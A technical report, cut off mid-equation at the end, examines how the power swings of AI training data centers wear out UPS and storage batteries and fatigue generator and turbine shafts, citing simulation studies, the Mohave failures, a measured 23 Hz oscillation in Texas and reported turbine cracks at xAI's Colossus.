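A UPS battery spends nearly all its life fully charged and idle. In traditional data centers, it typically carries the load for only a few seconds before on-site generators take over, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Designers therefore choose cells that can deliver a lot of power for a few minutes, even if they take hours to recharge. A battery that smooths load swings has to charge about as fast as it discharges. It also has to stay below full charge so it can absorb energy, and it needs cooling that can handle continuous current.

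Slow charging can disable a smoothing battery even if it has not aged. Batteries can usually discharge faster than they can charge. Thomas Raggi, a product manager at the equipment maker Vertiv, warns in *Rethinking battery roles in AI data centres* (2026) that a battery with too little charging capacity gradually runs down. Suppose a battery on the example campus supplies 250 MW in each high second but can take back only 200 MW in each low second. It loses 25 MW on average. An 83 MWh battery would fall from 95% full to 50% in an hour and a half, and it would be empty in just over three hours if smoothing continued. Raggi recommends reserving the energy below a set level, such as 50%, for outages. Smoothing then stops at that level, and the generators are exposed to the swings again.

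Many UPS batteries don't help smooth power swings. In the most common design for large sites, incoming power reaches the computers through the UPS electronics, and the battery contributes only if the voltage inside the UPS dips. Vertiv says sudden load steps can cause frequent small discharges that age the battery, and it sells a control that lets the UPS absorb steps of up to 100% of its rating without using the battery. Another Vertiv control uses the battery to steady the power drawn from the grid or generators. Raggi says more smoothing means more battery cycling. The first thing to check at a site is therefore the current at the battery's terminals. If it stays near zero while the load swings, cycling isn't wearing out the battery.

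Small, repeated overloads can also wear out a battery. Suppose the example campus exceeds the rating of its UPS by 100 MW for 50 milliseconds at the start of each high second, and the battery covers the excess. Each event takes only 1.4 kWh, but 43,200 events a day take 60 MWh. Over a year, that equals about 260 full discharges of an 83 MWh battery. Sealed lead-acid backup batteries typically survive a few hundred deep discharges, so one might wear out in a year or two even though nobody meant to use it for smoothing. *AI-Tolerant UPSs*, a Panel Builder & Systems Integrator article that promotes Schneider Electric's products, says sealed lead-acid batteries struggle with rapid load changes above 110% of rated load, while lithium-ion batteries handle them well.

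A battery's location also affects its life. Batteries in the racks sit on a shelf inches from the chips (Hawkins, 2026, *Batteries for AI Data Centres*). If that shelf runs hot, the cells age faster regardless of the load.

### How many full cycles the example campus would cause

If a battery absorbs the whole swing on the example campus, it discharges at 250 MW half the time, or 125 MW on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it discharges 1.1 million MWh. Dividing this by the battery's capacity gives the number of equivalent full cycles, which is how many times that much energy would empty a full battery.

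The table compares a battery storage system with a much smaller backup battery that could run the campus for five minutes at 1 GW. The last three rows show how soon each would reach a given cycle life if every small cycle caused its full share of wear.

| | 83 MWh backup battery | 500 MWh storage system |
|---|---|---|
| Current while smoothing | 3C | 0.5C |
| Capacity used in each two-second cycle | 0.08% | 0.014% |
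| Equivalent full cycles a day | 36 | 6 |
| Equivalent full cycles a year | about 13,000 | about 2,200 |
| Time to reach 300 cycles | 8 days | 7 weeks |
| Time to reach 1,000 cycles | 4 weeks | 5.5 months |
| Time to reach 6,000 cycles | 5.5 months | 2.7 years |

Rated cycle life varies widely between products. *Effects of cycling on lithium-ion battery hysteresis and overvoltage* gives makers' ratings for two small commercial cells. The nickel-based cell should still hold at least 78% of its capacity after 300 cycles, and the LFP cell should hold 70% after 1,000. Makers of large LFP cells for grid storage commonly quote 6,000 cycles or more.

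By this count, the backup battery would last between eight days and five and a half months, which is close to the "months or even weeks" in Malik's article. The claim is therefore at least arithmetically possible. But the example assumes an unusually large swing that never pauses, and the battery would last twice as long if the swing were half as large. The count also treats 1,200 tiny cycles as equal to one full cycle, which probably overstates the wear.

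Heat may be the more immediate problem for the small battery. If it lost 5% of the energy passing through it, it would give off about 6 MW of heat continuously. A 500 MWh system built from the same type of cell would give off about 1 MW, spread over six times as many cells, so each cell would produce one thirty-sixth as much heat. A room designed for an idle backup battery might not be able to remove 6 MW, and the battery would then overheat or shut down long before it wore out from cycling.

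### Why EasyRider projects a long life

*EasyRider*, published in April 2026 by Jensen and colleagues at Stanford, reaches a far more optimistic result. The team built a smoothing device for a single rack, in which electrical filters handle variations shorter than about 50 milliseconds and an LFP battery handles the rest. The prototype serves a 10-kilowatt load. According to the team's later paper on the same device, its battery holds 74 ampere-hours at about 100 volts. That is 7.4 kWh, or 44 minutes at full power, nearly nine times the backup battery's five minutes. The team admits that the battery is oversized, and smoothing uses less than 1% of its capacity.

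Software keeps the battery about half full. In one test, the charge drifted up to about 62% over a few hours without the software, and small corrective currents brought it back to 50% within 20 minutes. When the software predicts a break of more than four hours, it lowers the charge further to slow calendar aging.

The team used an aging model for LFP cells to estimate when the battery's capacity would fall to 80%. The model's input was the current that the battery's controller produced while smoothing the recorded power draw of a real training job. A power trace from NVIDIA H100 chips cycled the battery at an average of only about 0.05C, and the model predicted a life of roughly 60 years. A trace with deeper and more frequent swings raised the average to about 0.26C and cut the predicted life to about ten years.

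The team credits much of this durability to micro-cycles, which are charges and discharges that use a very small part of the capacity. Battery size probably explains more of it. If the quoted rates average charging and discharging together, 60 years at 0.05C is about 13,000 equivalent full cycles, and ten years at 0.26C is about 11,000. These totals are close, so in the model a battery wears out after a roughly fixed number of full cycles, which a larger battery takes longer to reach.

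This lets us roughly extrapolate the result to the example campus. The 500 MWh system runs at 0.5C, about twice the rate in EasyRider's harsher case, and would last about five years. The 83 MWh battery runs at 3C and would last about ten months by the same extrapolation. Its actual life would be shorter, because 3C exceeds the 2.4C discharge limit of the prototype's battery and would make the cells much hotter. EasyRider therefore doesn't contradict Malik's sources, because its battery is large for the swing it absorbs and theirs may have been small.

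The 60-year figure means that cycling would not end the battery's life, because calendar aging would probably do so decades earlier. Nobody has yet run the device for several years. In their later paper, Jensen and colleagues say that battery lifetime needs further experiments, and suggest that adding supercapacitors or flywheels might extend it.

### What experiments on micro-cycles found

Most aging experiments charge and discharge cells fully, so their results are of little use for judging a battery whose charge moves by a tenth of a percent at a time. *Impact of micro-cycles on the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries*, one of the experiments that EasyRider relies on, studied partial cycles of less than 2% of capacity that occur during a larger charge or discharge. Soto, Berrueta and colleagues (2022) concluded that the number of cycles measures a cell's use more accurately than the total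 charge moved. This means the extra charge moved by micro-cycles causes less wear than the same amount moved in larger cycles.

In a follow-up study, Nováková, Berrueta and colleagues (2024) examined the effect with impedance spectroscopy, which measures a cell's response to small currents at many frequencies and so helps distinguish the processes inside it. They describe micro-cycling as extending the battery's life.

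These results suggest the table's last three rows are too pessimistic, but they don't show by how much. Soto and colleagues added micro-cycles to ordinary deep cycles, while a smoothing battery may do almost nothing but micro-cycles. The example campus would also produce 300,000 micro-cycles in a week, whereas a hybrid car's battery needs to survive several hundred thousand shallow cycles over its whole life.

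The speed of the variation seems to matter as well as its depth. In tests on electric-car cells, current that varied over 10 to 100 seconds had a measurable effect on aging, while current that varied over one to 10 seconds did not. The example campus has a two-second cycle, which is in the range that had no measurable effect. But the deepest dips can be about 22 seconds apart, as in the trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their prototype, so they deserve more attention than the rapid ones.

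Jensen and colleagues explain that variation above about 1,000 hertz does little harm if the cells stay cool, because charge builds up and drains at the surface of the electrodes without moving lithium in and out of them. A load swing that lasts a second is much too slow for this to apply.

Some evidence points the other way. *Performance evaluation of sodium-ion batteries for microgrid and off-grid energy storage applications* compared three groups of cells after 500 equivalent full cycles each. Cells on a regular reference cycle kept 85.2% of their capacity, while those on irregular cycles imitating microgrid and off-grid use kept 81.9% and 79.8%. The same number of equivalent full cycles can therefore cause different amounts of wear. This doesn't overturn the micro-cycle findings, because sodium-ion cells are a different chemistry and the test didn't use one-second swings.

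### When to expect weeks and when to expect years

A more careful estimate separates the cycles by depth. *Analysis of Ageing Effect on Li-Polymer Batteries* proposes breaking a complicated record of battery use into simple cycles with a procedure called rainflow counting, then estimating the aging from each kind. In its simplest form, the share of life used is

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ and so on,

where n is the number of cycles recorded at a given depth and N is the number the cell can survive at that depth. The battery is worn out when the sum reaches 1.

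N is hard to find for very shallow cycles. To last ten years on the example campus, the 83 MWh battery would have to survive 158 million cycles of 0.08% each, and a test at the same pace would take ten years. Those cycles move as much energy as about 131,000 full cycles. If the cells are rated for 6,000 full cycles, the shallow cycles would have to cause less than a twentieth of the wear that full cycles cause for the same energy. For the 500 MWh system, about a quarter would be enough. The published experiments make a quarter believable, but relying on a twentieth would be risky.

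Job starts and faults cause deeper cycles. EasyRider limits changes in the power drawn from the grid to 10% of the rated load per second. If the example campus used the same limit, a sudden drop from full power to zero would send about 2.8 MWh into the battery. That is 0.6% of the large battery's capacity but 3.3% of the small one's, which exceeds the 2% limit Soto and colleagues used for micro-cycles.

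Replacement within weeks is therefore plausible for a small backup battery that absorbs most of a large swing, especially if it is lead-acid, poorly cooled or unable to recharge quickly. Such early replacement would be surprising for a large LFP system kept cool and about half full. If that system failed within months, a manufacturing defect, a cooling fault or a wrong control setting would be a more likely cause than cycling. Malik's sources may well be right about the batteries they saw, but their experience can't be applied to another site without knowing how large those batteries were compared with the swings.

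### Signs of wear to look for

Rising internal resistance is often the most useful early sign. It makes the battery's voltage sag further under load and turns more of the energy into heat. In the sodium-ion experiment, resistance rose by 39% to 74% while capacity fell by only 15% to 20%. On a site with load swings, an engineer can calculate resistance without a special test by dividing each sudden change in battery voltage by the change in current that caused it. Resistance readings are comparable only if they were taken at a similar temperature and charge level.

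Operators need to monitor the temperature of each cell because a room average can hide one hot module. A cell that is consistently warmer than its neighbors at the same current probably has higher resistance or poorer cooling. If all the cells warm up whenever a training job starts, the battery is absorbing more of the power swing than its cooling can handle.

A discharge test can understate lost capacity if it drains the battery too slowly. *Effects of cycling on lithium-ion battery hysteresis and overvoltage* put nickel-based cells through 350 cycles and found a 15% loss when it discharged them over about 25 hours, but a 20% loss at 1.5C (a nominal 40-minute discharge). An outage at full load would discharge the 83 MWh battery at 12C (a nominal five-minute discharge), so a battery could pass a slow test and still fail in an outage.

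The log should also record the charge level at the start of each outage. A healthy battery that smoothing has drained to 50% will carry the example campus for about two and a half minutes instead of five, which looks to the operator like lost capacity. The operator can tell the two apart by fully recharging the battery and repeating the discharge test. If the battery then lasts the full five minutes, the site needs a different charge setting or a faster charger, because a new battery would have the same problem.

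## Calculating fatigue in generator and turbine shafts

Any part of a load swing that batteries don't absorb reaches the generators and twists the shafts that join them to their turbines. To judge the damage, an engineer needs to know a shaft's natural twisting frequencies and how much stress it can withstand.

### The shaft as masses joined by springs

A large steam turbine-generator has several heavy parts on one line. There are usually high-, intermediate- and low-pressure turbines, then the generator's rotor, and often an exciter, which supplies the rotor's magnetizing current. The steel sections between them look rigid, but each one twists slightly under load, like a very stiff spring. Hossain and colleagues calculate the stiffness of a section as

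K = πGR⁴ / (2l),

where G is the steel's resistance to shear, R is the radius of the section and l is its length. Because stiffness grows with the fourth power of the radius, a section that is 10% thinner is about a third less stiff.

A disturbance makes the masses rock back and forth against one another while the whole shaft keeps turning. Each pattern of rocking is a torsional mode, and each has its own natural frequency. A shaft with five masses has four modes. A shaft with two masses has only one, at

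f = (1/2π) × √(K/I₁ + K/I₂),

where I₁ and I₂ are the rotational inertias of the masses, or how hard each is to speed up. Chatterjee, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations*, describe a 500 MVA hydroelectric unit of this kind. (MVA, or megavolt-amperes, is the usual unit for a generator's rating and is close to its maximum output in megawatts.) Its shaft has a stiffness of 18.66 billion newton-meters per radian, and the inertias are 1.68 million kg·m² for the turbine and 33.75 million for the generator. The formula gives 17 hertz.

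Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) report in *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation* (2026) that most generators have torsional modes between 5 and 55 hertz. They explain that designers keep these modes away from the grid frequency and twice that frequency, but that standard design doesn't consider loads that vary at other frequencies. Existing machines were not designed for AI training loads.

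### Why a small push builds a large twist

If a load pushes a shaft at its natural frequency, each push arrives while the shaft is already moving the same way. The vibration grows until damping (friction and other losses) removes as much energy in each cycle as the push adds. Turbine shafts have very little damping. Hossain and colleagues cite time constants of 4 to 30 seconds, the time a vibration left alone takes to shrink to about a third of its size. At 20 hertz, that is 80 to 600 cycles, so the effect of hundreds of small pushes can accumulate.

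Electranix's *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines* (2025), a study for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, shows how large the effect can be. Engineers simulated a 100 MW generator close to a load that jumped between 25 and 100 MW. The generator had a torsional mode at 12 hertz. They also simulated a load profile based on measured AI training, with and without an added 12 hertz oscillation.

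| Simulated load | Swing in generator output | Alternating shaft torque, as a multiple of rated torque |
|---|---|---|
| Square wave at 2 Hz | 33 MW | 0.23 |
| Square wave at 12 Hz | 12 MW | 5.1 |
| AI training profile | 6 MW | 0.04 |
| AI training profile with a 12 Hz oscillation | 8 MW | 0.99 |

At 12 hertz, the generator's output varied about a third as much as at 2 hertz, but the torque was 22 times as large. Distance from the load also reduced the torque much less at resonance. Adding line impedance between the generator and the load cut it by more than half at 2 hertz, but by only 10% at 12 hertz.

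The 2 hertz case was somewhat lucky because the square wave's components, at 2, 6, 10 and 14 hertz, missed the mode. A slightly different rate or an uneven split between high and low could have put a component at the mode's frequency.

Arritt and colleagues give similar results for two larger machines. When the output of an 892 MVA thermal unit varied by 4% of its rating at 15.7 hertz, one of its modes, the variation in shaft torque reached 104% of the rated torque, an amplification of 26 times. A 1,500 MVA nuclear unit amplified the variation 12 times at its own mode. At 6 hertz, where neither unit had a mode, the torque varied by about the same percentage as the power.

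### The shaft failures at Mohave

Electrical oscillations caused torsional vibration that damaged a generator shaft at Mohave, a power plant in southern Nevada, in 1970 and again in 1971. Each repair took several months. Both failures followed switching that left the generator connected through a single line with series capacitors. These capacitors let a long line carry more power, but they also form a circuit with the line's inductance, with its own natural frequency. NERC's *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011) puts this frequency between 10 and 50 hertz, the same range as many torsional modes.

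Current at the line's natural frequency twists the rotor at 60 hertz minus that frequency, so a line that resonates at 37.5 hertz acts on the shaft at 22.5 hertz. If the shaft also has a natural frequency there, its vibration strengthens the current, which twists the shaft harder. At Mohave, the damage was in the section between the generator and the exciter. Walker, Bowler and colleagues later measured the natural frequencies of the plant's second unit and its damping at various loads (*Results of subsynchronous resonance test at Mohave*, 1975).

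Mohave shows that an electrical oscillation in resonance with a shaft can destroy it even while the turbine is running normally. But the oscillation there reinforced itself. Load swings cause a forced oscillation, a repeated variation driven from outside, which stops growing once damping balances it and dies away when the load becomes steady. Mohave is therefore weak evidence that a data center would cause the same damage.

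Arritt and colleagues describe a cracked rotor that is a closer precedent for slow fatigue. The crack ran intermittently around the low-pressure rotor of a 617 MW unit. It started at small surface pits and grew mainly from the stress of torsional oscillation. Engineers caught it because the rotor's sideways vibration changed, and the repair took eight to ten months. Arritt and colleagues do not connect the crack with a data center.

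### From a power swing to a broken shaft

In May 2026, Hossain and colleagues at Penn State and Tesla published the most complete public procedure for calculating this kind of damage, with enough detail for others to check it. Tesla paid for the work and sells battery storage systems that can smooth such loads.

The calculation begins with a model of the shaft as masses and springs. For each shaft section and each frequency, the model gives the stress caused by one megawatt of variation in the generator's output. The stress is proportional to the difference in angle between the two ends of the section.

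An engineer then compares the stress with the steel's stress-life curve, also called an S-N curve. Laboratories produce this curve by loading specimens back and forth at various stresses and counting the cycles until each one breaks. For steel, the curve flattens at a low stress called the endurance limit, below which the metal can survive a practically unlimited number of cycles.

Real shafts have a lower fatigue limit than laboratory specimens. Chatterjee and colleagues start from a laboratory limit of about half the steel's ultimate strength, or 290 megapascals if that is lower, and multiply it by 0.4 to 0.5 for a rough forged surface and by 0.5 to 0.6 for a large diameter. Those two corrections alone leave 20% to 30% of the laboratory value.

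A working shaft also carries a steady stress, because it transmits the turbine's power to the generator. This leaves less room for alternating stress. The Goodman correction accounts for it with a straight line:

largest safe alternating stress = Sₑ × (1 − σₘ / Sᵤ),

where Sₑ is the endurance limit, σₘ is the steady stress and Sᵤ is the stress at which the steel breaks in a single pull. If the steady stress is a quarter of the breaking stress, the shaft can tolerate only three quarters of its endurance limit.

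Dividing this safe stress by the stress per megawatt gives the largest safe power variation for one section at one frequency. The weakest section sets the limit for the whole shaft. Hossain and colleagues also limit the generator's speed variation, because turbine blades can vibrate dangerously when they spin faster or slower than normal.

A real load contains many frequencies at once. Considering the shaft alone, the variation is safe if

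P₁/L₁ + P₂/L₂ + P₃/L₃ and so on ≤ 1,

where each P is the amplitude of the power variation at one frequency and each L is the limit there. Hossain and colleagues then adopt a simpler and stricter rule, in which all the amplitudes added together must stay below the lowest limit at any frequency. This protects the shaft wherever the load's frequencies happen to fall, but it treats slow, harmless variations as though they were all at the worst frequency.

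The last step is to work out how much of a data center's load swing reaches each generator. Hossain and colleagues change the load slightly in a network model and record the change in each generator's output. If a generator picks up 28% of the load change, the data center's load can vary by up to about 3.5 times that generator's limit.

When the stress exceeds the endurance limit, engineers estimate how long the shaft will last in the same way as they do for batteries. They use rainflow counting to count the stress cycles, then add up the share of life each cycle uses. For metals, this sum is called the Palmgren-Miner rule.

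Torsional vibration adds stress cycles quickly. At 22.5 hertz, a shaft goes through 1.9 million cycles a day. If a certain stress would break the shaft after 10 million cycles, continuous vibration at that stress would break it in about five days. If the load fluctuated at the shaft's torsional natural frequency only 1% of the time, the shaft would last about 17 months.

### What the safe limits come to

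Hossain and colleagues tested the procedure on benchmark model grids. In a modified version of the IEEE 4-machine system, two thermal generators could tolerate variations with amplitudes of 1.17% and 1.02% of their ratings at the worst frequency, or about 10 MW for generators of roughly 900 MVA.

The simplified network method let the data center's power vary by 32 MW at one connection point and 11 MW at another. A full dynamic model allowed 71 and 74 MW at the same points, so the simplified method was too strict by a factor of about two at the first and more than six at the second. In a simulation of a 32 MW oscillation at the first point, deliberately tuned to a torsional mode at 20 hertz, the shaft stress stayed below the safe limit.

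The most alarming result comes from a modified IEEE 68-bus system with twelve data centers. Each data center's load varied by an amount that would be safe on its own, between 35 and 84 MW. The loads were tuned to 7.8 hertz, a mode of one generator, with a further component at 23.4 hertz. Together they caused a variation of 55.6 MW at that generator, whose limit was 18.8 MW. The shaft section between its intermediate- and low-pressure turbines would break, according to the fatigue calculation.

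To keep every shaft safe, the twelve data centers had to limit their power variations to between 6 and 13 MW each, which cut their combined allowance from 752 to 122 MW. A site can therefore pass a study of its own load and still contribute to a shaft failure when its neighbors are also running.

Several other sources put the limit near 1% of a generator's rating, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, consider sustained variations above 1% to 2% a credible risk. Siemens Energy (2025) gives the same range for variations at the generator's terminals, but only as a suggestion. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, illustrate the limit with simple arithmetic. If a shaft can endure an alternating torque of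 10% of its rated torque, and resonance amplifies variations ten times, the limit is 1%, or 1 MW for a 100 MW generator.

Both inputs in that example are illustrative. With the amplification of 26 that Arritt and colleagues calculated for their thermal unit, the same torque limit would allow only 0.4%. So 1% is a reasonable screening figure, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular machine.

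### How narrow the dangerous frequencies are

*DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Dartmouth and the grid operator ISO New England, examines how the limit changes with frequency. Its method calculates the response of the network and the shafts together, instead of treating the network as a fixed set of shares. The researchers applied it to the IEEE 39-bus system, a model grid with ten generators, using shaft data from three real generating units.

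They assumed that each shaft could endure an alternating torque of 10% of its rated value. With the data center at one connection point, the smallest allowed amplitude was 1.17 MW, at 22.39 hertz. Away from the torsional modes, the limit rose to hundreds or thousands of megawatts. A single limit for all frequencies would therefore be either far too loose at the modes or far too strict at almost every other frequency.

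The paper's damping figures can be used to estimate the width of the dangerous frequency range. For the 22.39 hertz mode, a load at 22.5 hertz, 0.11 hertz away, produces about 31% of the peak torque. That would raise the limit from 1.17 MW to about 3.8 MW. This estimate does not include the other modes nearby.

Resonance also takes time to develop. In a detailed simulation of the same mode, the torque took about 19 seconds to come within 1% of its final size. Some modes near 30 hertz had so little damping that, by the same arithmetic, they would take more than 10 minutes. To produce the full response, a load would have to hold its frequency to within about a thousandth of a hertz for that long.

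Torque also depended heavily on where the oscillation entered the system. When Tang and colleagues applied the same 20 MW oscillation at each of 29 connection points, the largest torque anywhere in the system ranged from 2.5 to 11.5 times the rated torque, peak to peak. For the assumed torque limit, that corresponds to an allowable oscillation of 1.6 MW at the best location and 0.35 MW at the worst.

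Each generator needs to be checked at the other machines' natural frequencies as well as its own. Three of the ten generators had their largest torque at a mode that belonged mainly to another machine, and that torque was 1.2 to 2.1 times the torque at their own main mode. One generator's output also varied by 26 MW when the load varied by 20 MW, because the vibrating rotor added to the oscillation. A method that divides the load's variation among the generators can't reproduce this.

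### Why hydroelectric units may cope better

Water flowing past a hydroelectric turbine damps its vibration, and the generator, which is usually much heavier than the turbine, also helps limit it. Chatterjee and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated three units with torsional modes at 6.26, 8.14 and 17 hertz. They calculated fatigue for the two lower-frequency units, which they based on machines at the Grand Coulee dam in Washington State.

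Each unit ran at about 80% of its rated power while a data center load oscillated exactly at the unit's mode. Output swung by 3 MW peak to peak in the 60 MVA unit and by 50 MW in the 715 MVA unit. The Goodman safety factors were 5.9 and 3.8, respectively; a factor below 1 means that fatigue would eventually break the shaft. These machines therefore had a comfortable margin even with swings several times the usual 1% guideline.

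The result is encouraging but not conclusive for Grand Coulee, because the shaft data date from 1979 and the team had to assume the properties of the steel. Damping in water is also hard to estimate, and reducing the assumed turbine damping by about a fifth made the third unit's resonance substantially stronger. Chatterjee and colleagues advise particular care with Kaplan turbines, which have propeller-like blades. These turbines tend to be heavier relative to their generators, which lowers the natural frequency and can increase the amplification.

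### A measured oscillation at 23 hertz

The studies so far simulate oscillations, but a large load in Texas has produced one at a similar frequency on a real grid. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) describes an event that ERCOT recorded in October 2024. When a large electronic load drew about 320 MW, its power began to oscillate 23 times a second. In tests a week later, the oscillation measured 50 MW from peak to peak (an amplitude of 25 MW). It disappeared when the load drew less power.

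The first measurements showed a 25 MW oscillation at 7.5 hertz, and only higher-resolution data revealed that the real frequency was 22.5 hertz. An instrument that takes 30 samples a second would produce this error, because the two frequencies look the same at that rate. ERCOT's Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, now say that more than 30 samples a second may be necessary to see such oscillations.

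The oscillation probably came from the controllers in the load's power supplies, not from a computing pattern. Fan and colleagues traced it to them by modeling the load as a cryptocurrency mine. Each controller is designed to hold an internal voltage steady by adjusting the current it draws. Drawing more current slightly lowers the grid voltage, which affects the power that arrives, and at high load the controllers kept overcorrecting. In the simulation, the load oscillated at 320 MW but not at 240 MW. The team tuned the controller settings to reproduce the event, so the explanation is well supported but not directly observed. A firmware upgrade ended the real oscillation.

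This matters for AI sites because their servers also have power supplies with voltage controllers. Fan and colleagues cite a 2017 oscillation at Meta's data centers that investigators traced to this kind of control. A site could therefore excite a shaft even if its computing load were steady, and smoothing the GPUs' work in software would not prevent it.

The Texas event shows that a large load can cause an oscillation of many megawatts in the torsional range, but Fan and colleagues report no harm to a generator. An oscillation at 23 hertz is dangerous only if a nearby generator has a torsional mode very close to that frequency.

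### How the example campus compares with the limits

The 22.5 hertz component of the example campus's load has an amplitude of 6.5 MW if each change in power takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.7 MW if it takes 100 milliseconds. Both limits from *DC-TORQ* are also amplitudes, so they are directly comparable with these figures.

With the slower ramp, the campus would stay below the 1.17 MW limit even if the component fell exactly on the 22.39 hertz mode. The faster ramp would put it at more than five times the limit, and the alternating torque would reach about 56% of its rated value. At the worst of the 29 locations, where the limit is about 0.35 MW, even the slower ramp would produce twice the limit.

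The campus starts close to that mode, but not exactly on it. If each cycle took 2.01 seconds instead of 2, the component would move from 22.5 to 22.39 hertz. An ordinary software change could easily lengthen the cycle by that much.

Staying at resonance is harder, because the pushes must keep time with a vibration that repeats every 45 milliseconds. A few steps that each come 20 milliseconds early or late would put the pushes almost half a cycle out of time, so they would partly cancel instead of building up.

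An isolated site needs a different comparison because its own generators have to supply the whole swing. Suppose the campus has no batteries and runs on 1,000 MW of turbines that share the load in proportion to their ratings. The table shows four components of the load as percentages of the generators' rating.

| Frequency | 10 ms ramp | 100 ms ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 Hz | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 11.5 Hz | 1.4% | 0.2% |
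| 15.5 Hz | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 22.5 Hz | 0.7% | 0.07% |

By the 1% guideline, a machine with a mode below about 15 hertz would be at greater risk with the fast ramp than one with a mode at 22.5 hertz. With the slow ramp, the risk would be greater for a machine with a mode below about 7 hertz. The manufacturer's list of torsional frequencies is therefore one of the first documents to ask for.

The main swing, at 0.5 hertz, may be a bigger problem at such a site than any resonance. Each turbine's output would swing between 50% and 100% of its rated power every two seconds, so the shaft torque would vary by roughly 25% of its rated value above and below the average. General guidance from EPRI (2026) is that variations above 10% of rated torque will cause trouble even away from resonance, and that some designs need a tighter limit. At 43,200 cycles a day, the shafts would reach 10 million cycles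 in less than eight months.

The slow swing is much less of a concern for shafts on a large grid. If a 900 MVA generator took 5% of the campus's swing, its output would vary by 12.5 MW above and below its average, or 1.4% of its rating. Without resonance, that is well below EPRI's threshold. The danger from slow swings is therefore mainly at isolated sites and at generators very close to a large data center.

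### What the calculations leave open

Most of the alarming figures come from loads that researchers deliberately tuned to a torsional mode. This is the right way to find a safe limit, but it does not show how often a real load would match a mode. When Electranix used its imitation of a measured AI training profile without an added oscillation, the alternating torque was only 4% of the rated value. Zhang and Rose point out that load patterns are poorly defined and can change with software.

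Damping is the least certain part of the shaft models. Arritt and colleagues say that good models match measured torsional frequencies closely, but that manufacturers often don't document damping well. For their thermal unit, assuming 1% damping reduced the amplification from 26 to 16. Damping also depends on the surrounding grid. When Tang and colleagues replaced one generator with power electronics, a mode of a neighboring generator lost about 17% of its damping.

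Shaft strength is nearly as uncertain. Zhang and Rose report that generator owners can't say exactly how much torque variation is unacceptable, and Shamseldein and colleagues note that manufacturers often keep the necessary models and damage curves confidential. Older machines may also have pits, worn couplings or damage from past faults that don't appear in drawings. The 10% torque limit in *DC-TORQ* is therefore an assumption, and halving it would halve every limit derived from it.

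These calculations mostly concern the shaft, but other parts can fail too. Arritt and colleagues list blades, couplings and the retaining rings that hold the generator's windings in place. The natural frequencies of these parts are often unavailable, so a generator could pass a shaft study and still have a vulnerable blade.

There is also no well-documented public case of an AI data center breaking a generator shaft. Shamseldein and colleagues list oscillations but no broken shafts, and Malik reports cracked turbines without the load records needed to establish a cause. This is only modestly reassuring, because large AI sites are new, few generators have instruments that measure torsional vibration, and a crack can remain hidden until an inspection.

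Still, the absence of reported failures is some evidence that sustained, severe resonance is uncommon. A shaft continuously stressed well above its endurance limit at 20 hertz could break within days or weeks, and large training clusters have been running since 2023. If such resonance were common, failures would probably have become public by now. Brief or mild resonance could use up a shaft's fatigue life over years without anyone noticing. Torsional sensors on the generators nearest a large data center are the most direct way to find out whether this is happening.

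## Judging cracks and breakages in on-site turbines and engines

Load swings can damage an on-site turbine or engine even if they never match the frequency of one of its torsional modes. They change the machine's speed, its temperature and the position of its fuel valve, and each of these changes wears out different parts. Malik's article gives too little detail to tell what broke the turbines and engines it describes, but an outsider can still judge which explanations are physically plausible. Their plausibility depends heavily on whether the site had a working grid connection.

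### The reported cases

An unnamed person told Malik that turbines had cracked at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, and that the site had batteries to smooth the power swings and reduce the strain on the turbines. The article doesn't specify how many turbines cracked, which part cracked or when.

According to the Chinese summary by 董, xAI installed the batteries after the cracks appeared, which would suggest that the company blamed the load swings. The English article doesn't give the order. In February 2025, about seven months after Colossus opened, Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, already described Tesla Megapacks (container-sized batteries) as a buffer against surges at the site. If those batteries were a response to the cracks, the turbines must have cracked within the first few months.

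Conditions in those months were harsh. Colossus could draw only 7 MW from the grid at launch, enough for 4% of its 100,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators*. Mobile generators had to supply the rest. The blog Next Big Future quotes an account in which xAI noticed rapid power fluctuations when training started, then used the generators to charge Megapacks and ran the training jobs from the batteries. The account mentions trouble with the power infrastructure, but no cracks. The site later got a much stronger grid supply, which a second substation was expected to bring to 300 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*.

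The UK case has a named source, Andrew Cunningham of GeoPura, and involves much smaller data centers. GeoPura sells hydrogen for power smoothing, so Cunningham has reason both to know about such failures and to talk about them. Malik doesn't identify the sites or the turbines, or say whether the data centers were training AI models.

Several unnamed sources told Malik that "cranks" had broken off in the small gas engines. 董 translates this as crankshafts, which is the most likely meaning. A crankshaft turns the up-and-down motion of the pistons into rotation, and an engine can't run with a broken one.

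No operator, manufacturer, insurer or regulator seems to have publicly confirmed any of these cases. Malik interviewed insurers, but the article quotes none of them on a damaged turbine or engine. The version in Carrier Management, which insurers read, repeated the claims a week later without adding a case. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against the claims, because the companies involved have little to gain from publicity. Air permits are unlikely to help confirm the cases, since they cover emissions, not the condition of the machines.

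The turbines' owners may be a better source. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that xAI relies on rented turbines, with about 240 MW at the Memphis site, and that Solaris Energy Infrastructure is a major supplier. A rental company would normally keep inspection records for each machine. Solaris is also listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so a costly run of failures would probably show up in its accounts.

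### Why an isolated site has the hardest time

At a site with no grid connection, the rotors of the on-site machines take the whole of each load swing at first, instead of sharing it with hundreds of other generators. The swing equation gives the resulting change in frequency:

df/dt = ΔP × f₀ / (2HS)

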